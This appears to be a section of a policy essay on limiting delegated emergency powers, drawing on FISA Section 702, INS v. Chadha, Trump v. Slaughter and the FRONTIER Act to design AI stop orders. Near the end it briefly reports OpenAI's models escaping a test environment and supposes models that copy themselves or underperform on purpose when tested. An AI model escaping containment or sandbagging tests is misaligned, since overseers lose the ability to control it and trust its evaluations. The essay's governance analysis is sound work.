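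## Limits that can be set before the abuses are known

Legislatures delegate mainly because an agency will know things that legislators don't. The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran tested this explanation in *Delegating Powers* (1999). They recorded how much discretion each of 257 important American laws from 1947 to 1992 gave the executive branch, and how many restrictions came with it. Congress delegated more in technically complex fields, and less when the other party held the presidency. Members seem to have weighed an agency's knowledge against the risk that it would do things they disliked.

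In a simple model of this reasoning, a legislature has an ideal policy, and its loss is the square of the distance between that policy and the outcome. If the legislature writes detailed rules itself, it has to guess the conditions they will apply to, and its average loss is σ², the variance of those conditions. An agency can observe the conditions first and achieve the outcome it wants, but that outcome is a distance a from the legislature's ideal, so the legislature loses a² by delegating. It does better by delegating if a² is less than σ². For example, if σ² is 4 and a is 1, the legislature loses 1 by delegating and an average of 4 by writing the rules itself.

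Agencies change, however. Let p be the probability that the agency later drifts to a larger distance b, perhaps because a new president appoints different people. Let r be the probability that somebody then corrects the misuse by taking the power back, which returns the loss to σ². Delegation now pays if

(1 − p)a² + p[(1 − r)b² + rσ²] < σ²

If b is 5 and nobody corrects misuse, the left side is 1 + 24p, and delegation is worthwhile only while p is below 0.125. If r is 0.5, the left side is 1 + 13.5p, and delegation is worthwhile while p is below about 0.22. The table gives the highest risk of drift at which delegation is still worthwhile.

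| | Drift to b = 5 | Drift to b = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Correction half the time | 22% | 55% |
| Correction nine times in ten | 59% | 86% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure p for an agency that doesn't exist yet. But in this example, narrowing the power so that a drifting official can reach only 3 helps more than correcting half of all misuse. Because losses are squared, the worst abuses count most, so legislators who can't predict p have good reason to start by limiting what the worst plausible official could do.

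The speed of correction matters too. Suppose a power lasts ten years and officials misuse it for the first nine, as they did with phone records under section 215. The legislature gets relief for only a tenth of the time, which is like an r of 0.1. Delegation is then worthwhile only if p is below 13.7%, a threshold barely higher than with no correction.

### What the model leaves out

An average loss gives no extra weight to catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 4,000 has the same average as a certain loss of 4, but a country might never recover from the larger loss. The risk of catastrophe can favor delegation if the authority might prevent an engineered pandemic, or count against it if the authority might help a president become impossible to remove.

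The model also treats r as fixed, but an agency can weaken the people who are supposed to correct it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The FBI can then search the collection for Americans' messages. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. But officials also had filter tools that could narrow a broad search to particular people, including Americans, and the government didn't log this as searching. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which is openly critical of the program, points out that these searches therefore escaped both audits and the annual count. Nobody outside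 the government knows how many searches are missing, so Congress can't safely use the official figures to judge whether its reforms worked.

### Eighteen years of expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the burden of winning a vote from the power's critics to its supporters. Congress passed section 702 in 2008 with such a clause, and every renewal has set a new date. Congress has also amended the law mainly when renewing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

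CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) counts 56 changes in the 2024 renewal. The renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and required the FBI to discipline staff who searched improperly. But it also let agencies collect information about the drug trade, and required more kinds of companies to help them. An expiry date gives critics of a power a chance to restrict it, but it also gives supporters a chance to expand it.

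In April 2026, House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal of the surveillance law, and then the 18-month renewal that President Trump had demanded (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress extended the law to 30 April and then to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The House did pass a three-year renewal that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency, but the Senate voted 47–52 against taking it up. Meanwhile, Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for the law then collapsed, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The law expired for the first time on 12 June.

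Collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders stay in force until they expire, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until 17 March 2027. In November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal because companies might start refusing to cooperate.

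Some senior Democrats also wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Representative Jim Himes warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Senator Mark Warner thought a renewal could pass in 2026 only as part of a larger bill. More than two dozen groups asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the annual defense bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. They objected because a sunset clause is meant to make a surveillance power's supporters win a separate vote to renew it, which they don't have to do if members can reject the power only by rejecting the whole defense bill.

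The independent counsel law is a better example of a sunset clause working. Congress passed it in 1978 so that court-appointed prosecutors could investigate senior officials, and let it expire for good in 1999. By then, both parties had seen these prosecutors pursue their own presidents' administrations, and few members wanted to keep the law. Sunset clauses seem to work best when members of Congress have themselves been affected by the power they are voting on.

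An expiry date would give AI developers a regular chance to end the authority by preventing agreement on a renewal, and they could afford to lobby hard each time. A legislature that worries more about a weak regulator than an abusive one might reasonably choose a distant expiry date or none.

### What judges do with a government's request

The surveillance court turned down only about a dozen of the government's almost 34,000 applications under FISA between 1979 and 2012, but it was less passive than this figure makes it look. In 2013, its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, reported that about 24% of the matters the court received over three months had changed substantially after its questions. Officials probably also dropped some weak requests because they knew a judge would read them.

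But the judges usually heard only the government's side. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Page couldn't point them out because he didn't know about the applications.

Under section 702, the court reviews even less, because it approves the government's procedures once a year, not the individual targets, of whom there were an estimated 349,823 in 2025. In March 2026, the judges objected to the search filters but approved another year of surveillance, according to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The administration missed its own September deadline to review the ruling for release. A judge who must approve or reject a whole program that the government considers vital will be reluctant to reject it over one bad practice.

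Congress can also loosen rules that judges have tightened. In January 2007, the surveillance court let the government decide whether there was probable cause to link a person to al-Qaeda. In May, the court took back that decision and required its approval for each target. The government complained of an "intelligence gap", and in August Congress passed a temporary law that ended the requirement for many foreign targets.

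Judges have been harder on the government when someone argued against it. Importers, for example, sued over the 2025 tariffs and won. A company that received a stop order would be a similarly determined opponent, but a secret demand for users' conversations with a model would share the surveillance court's main weakness, which is that the judge usually hears only the government. Congress partly addressed this for FISA in 2015 by creating a panel of outside lawyers whom the court can ask to argue for privacy. An AI law could require such a lawyer whenever the authority asked for private conversations.

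### How Congress lost its veto

By the early 1970s, the United States had been in a declared state of emergency for four decades, because nobody had ended the one that Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The President could still declare an emergency, but Congress could end it by a majority vote of both chambers, without his signature. Each chamber was supposed to consider every six months whether to end the emergency.

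In 1983, the Supreme Court removed this check in a deportation case, *INS v. Chadha*. The Attorney General had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a Kenyan-born student with an expired visa, to stay in the country, and the House of Representatives used a similar veto to have him deported. The Court ruled that Congress can't change people's legal rights this way and has to pass a measure through both chambers and send it to the President. Congress amended the emergencies law in 1985 to comply, so a president can now veto an attempt to end an emergency he declared.

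Neither chamber voted on ending an emergency until 2019, when Trump declared one to pay for a border wall. The House voted 245–182 to end it, and the Senate agreed, 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. In 2023, Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency, but President Biden signed the resolution and had planned to end the emergency a month later anyway.

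The 1976 act also makes each emergency expire after a year, but the President can renew it himself. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. An expiry date is a weak limit when whoever holds the power also decides whether to extend it. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders have this problem, because the Secretary of Commerce could renew them based on his own new findings.

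Congress can get around the *Chadha* ruling by making an emergency measure expire unless both chambers vote to continue it. The President then needs Congress to agree and can't use a veto to keep the measure in force. Under the 1974 trade law that Trump turned to after losing the tariff case, measures expire this way after 150 days. For a stop order, Congress could let the Secretary renew once and require a vote after that. Congress might fail to vote in time when the danger was real, so it would be sensible to let a judge extend the order for a few weeks.

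### Separating the promoter from the regulator

Several later agencies have had the same conflict between promotion and safety as the Atomic Energy Commission. The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and regulated drilling safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, the Interior Department divided these jobs among three bodies.

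The split removed an obvious conflict but may not have fixed the main problem. Christopher Carrigan, who studied the agency, argued in 2013 that it had largely done what politicians and the public asked for, which was to produce more domestic oil. A separate safety office would have faced the same pressure, since the same politicians would have chosen its head and set its budget.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also shows why changing an agency's formal duties may not be enough. Congress removed most of the agency's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. Two decades later, the FAA still left much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, because it lacked the staff and detailed knowledge to do it all. An AI regulator would probably have the same trouble, because developers can pay researchers far more than the government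 can.

However, separation is easy to arrange and removes one reason for leniency. In the delegation model, moving the power to issue stop orders out of the Commerce Department would reduce a more reliably than b, because an official with no duty to promote business can still misuse that power for a president.

### A commission the President can fire

Until June 2026, the obvious solution for a legislator who distrusted presidents was an independent commission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had five members from both parties who served seven-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service didn't fit his priorities, and Slaughter sued.

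On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected commissioners like her from being removed at will. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the President. He also thought that insulating officials from the President doesn't take them out of politics, because it mostly makes them more dependent on Congress, and that voters know whom to blame if one elected person is responsible.

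This argument has some force, but voters can blame a president only for misuse they hear about, and a second-term president can't run again. It is also unlikely to reassure someone who supports a dangerous power only because an independent body will hold it.

A new AI commission would have few ways around the ruling. On the same day, the Court cited the Federal Reserve's unusual history in letting Lisa Cook keep her seat on its board while she challenged her dismissal. Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority against Slaughter, wrote that the two decisions were in "serious tension". An AI commission could not rely on a history like the Fed's. If it issued stop orders, it would clearly be acting against private parties, so the President could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The independent AI safety agency that Senator-elect Abdul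 El-Sayed wants would have this problem if it could give orders.

Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. An AI inspectorate of this kind could examine models or review how officials had used their powers, and publish what it found. It couldn't order anybody to stop, but its reports would make misuse harder to hide. The ruling concerns only the federal government, so states can protect their own regulators as far as their constitutions allow.

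According to a footnote in the opinion, when the Court strikes down a protection against dismissal, it has generally left the rest of the law intact. Congress might therefore give a commission broad powers because it expects the commission to be independent, only for the President to gain control of those powers. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that independence had been central to Congress's plans for these agencies. A future law could deal with this by stating that the commission's power to issue orders ends if a court removes the commissioners' protection against dismissal. Courts usually follow such clauses, though not always.

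In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects policy to swing more between presidents as a result. In the model, b should therefore reflect the worst president who might plausibly win in the next few decades, because the expected views of a careful commissioner are no longer a safe guide.

### Do stronger emergency powers save lives?

Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, two economists who study constitutions, compared emergency rules across countries in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022). About nine in ten constitutions contain such rules. The researchers scored the rules by features such as who can declare an emergency, who has to approve it, and what extra powers the government gets. They combined these scores with records of natural disasters and measures of human rights.

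Bjørnskov and Voigt found that earthquakes and floods of a given severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, even though emergency powers are supposed to save lives. Human rights also suffered more after disasters where an emergency was easier to declare. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

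This casts doubt on the assumption that stronger powers at least bring more safety, but it doesn't prove that the powers cause deaths. Countries don't choose constitutions at random. A country with weak administration and frequent unrest might give its leaders sweeping powers and also have badly built houses. Statistical controls can account for some of these differences, but not for unmeasured ones. Death counts are also less reliable in poor countries, and what officials do can differ greatly from the constitution's text.

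The result is even less direct evidence about the United States, where most emergency powers come from ordinary laws. A flood is also unlike a dangerous AI model, because stopping one company's product requires much less from a government than rescuing a city. The finding about human rights is more relevant, since it suggests that both the conditions for starting an emergency and how long it lasts matter.

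### Better terms for a stop order

The FRONTIER Act's harm threshold is less restrictive than it sounds, because it sets the size of the harm but not its likelihood. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the risk has to be "foreseeable" and "material". A Secretary who acted on a 1% chance and one who required a 50% chance could both claim to be following the law. Legislators might reasonably refuse to write a number into the bill, since nobody can estimate these chances precisely. But they could require the Secretary to state his own estimate, so that a court could compare it with the evidence and with his earlier orders.

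The AI Kill Switch Act grants a power that can be used only after an incident has happened. This makes it harder to invent an emergency, but it also means the power can't prevent the first disaster.

Written findings raise r only if someone outside the agency reads them. The surveillance court's March 2026 ruling was still secret in the autumn. Under the FRONTIER Act, each order would also have to state what the company must do to get it lifted, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company had done so. This rule is valuable because it makes it harder for officials to keep adding demands. It would work better if each order lapsed unless the department published a redacted version within, say, two weeks. The government missed its deadline for reviewing the surveillance ruling, and the surveillance continued.

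The bill's weakest point is that a provisional order could last 45 days before a court could normally review it. The export-control order against Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so a Secretary using the bill's powers could have obtained the same promises without defending the order in court. Anthropic's October draft would have a judge decide first, which protects companies better than the bill does but gives the public less protection.

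Verifiers are among the people most likely to notice that a model or a safety framework has gone wrong, so letting developers choose and pay them would lower r. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, which might reveal a problem. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund could help prevent one. Medieval Italian cities held back part of a podestà's salary until his audit was over, and a fund could do the same with verifiers' fees.

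After the *Slaughter* ruling, a president can fire almost any federal official who contradicts him about a model, but he can't fire a private verifier's staff, an advantage the bill's sponsors may not have planned. He could still press the Under Secretary to revoke the verifier's licence, so the grounds for revocation should be narrow, and the verifier should be able to challenge the decision in court.

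Trahan's summary gives no date on which the power to issue orders would end. If Congress added one, perhaps after five years, it should also decide what happens to orders already in force. Letting them run for their remaining days, at most 90, would avoid a sudden gap and still end them sooner than the nine months allowed under section 702. The limits on state law should end on the same date as the power, so that states could enforce their own rules again.

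### Can safeguards keep up with an emergency?

A power meant for emergencies is useless if officials must complete a long procedure before using it. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for AI, because agencies work much more slowly than the technology changes. Someone who expects a model to copy itself onto other computers within hours will want officials to be able to act without holding a hearing first.

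Most of the safeguards discussed here can operate after an order takes effect, so they wouldn't delay it. FISA already lets the Attorney General approve individual surveillance at once in an emergency, but he or she has to apply to the court within seven days. If the FRONTIER Act had the same deadline, the longest period without a judge would fall from 45 days to seven, and the Secretary could still issue the order immediately.

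In the United States, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out immediately, and the mine's owner can challenge the order afterwards. In most other workplaces, a federal inspector has to persuade the employer to act or ask a judge for an order. The mine rule makes more sense where an hour's delay could kill people and a mistaken order stops production for a day. Suspending a frontier model that hospitals and banks rely on could do much more damage than closing a mine for a day. That is a reason for a court to review a suspension quickly, though not necessarily before it takes effect.

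A federal court can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary, and the order normally expires after 14 days. Requiring a judge's approval in advance would therefore be less of an obstacle than its critics fear, provided the department had already gathered its evidence.

Gathering the evidence may well take longer than getting a judge's approval. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI said its own models were involved. Until then, an official with unlimited power to stop models wouldn't necessarily have known which one to stop. Incident reports and inspectors inside the companies would have saved more time than removing the need for a judge's approval.

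Legislators can also make some decisions in advance. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a plan that borrows from banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators would announce which test results trigger tighter controls, such as cutting a model off from the network or restricting its tools. If a model then produced any of those results, the controls would tighten without a new debate. This is faster than an emergency order, and because everyone knows the triggers beforehand, an official has less room to single out a company.

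The plan depends on good measurements. One of Mehta's scores multiplies the computing power used to train a model by its autonomy and its reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A powerful model sealed inside a test environment would otherwise score almost nothing, so Mehta adds a minimum for reach. That seems wise, since OpenAI's models were in a test environment when they escaped. Another score counts hours of expert testing and gives more weight to testers with better access. With equally independent testers, 40 hours with full access to a model's internals would count as 40, while 100 hours of asking it questions from outside would count as 20. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, and developers would have strong reasons to dispute them.

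Triggers can also miss a danger that nobody anticipated, or a model that performs badly on purpose when it recognizes a test, so an official would still need the power to act on other evidence. Because that power is the easiest to abuse, it should have the shortest time limit and the earliest review.

Even a stop order issued without any safeguards would be too slow for some emergencies, because an AI agent can break into a system in less time than it takes to reach the Secretary of Commerce. For those cases, developers need automatic shutdown systems that work without anyone's permission. An authority can inspect these systems months before an emergency, when there is time for hearings.
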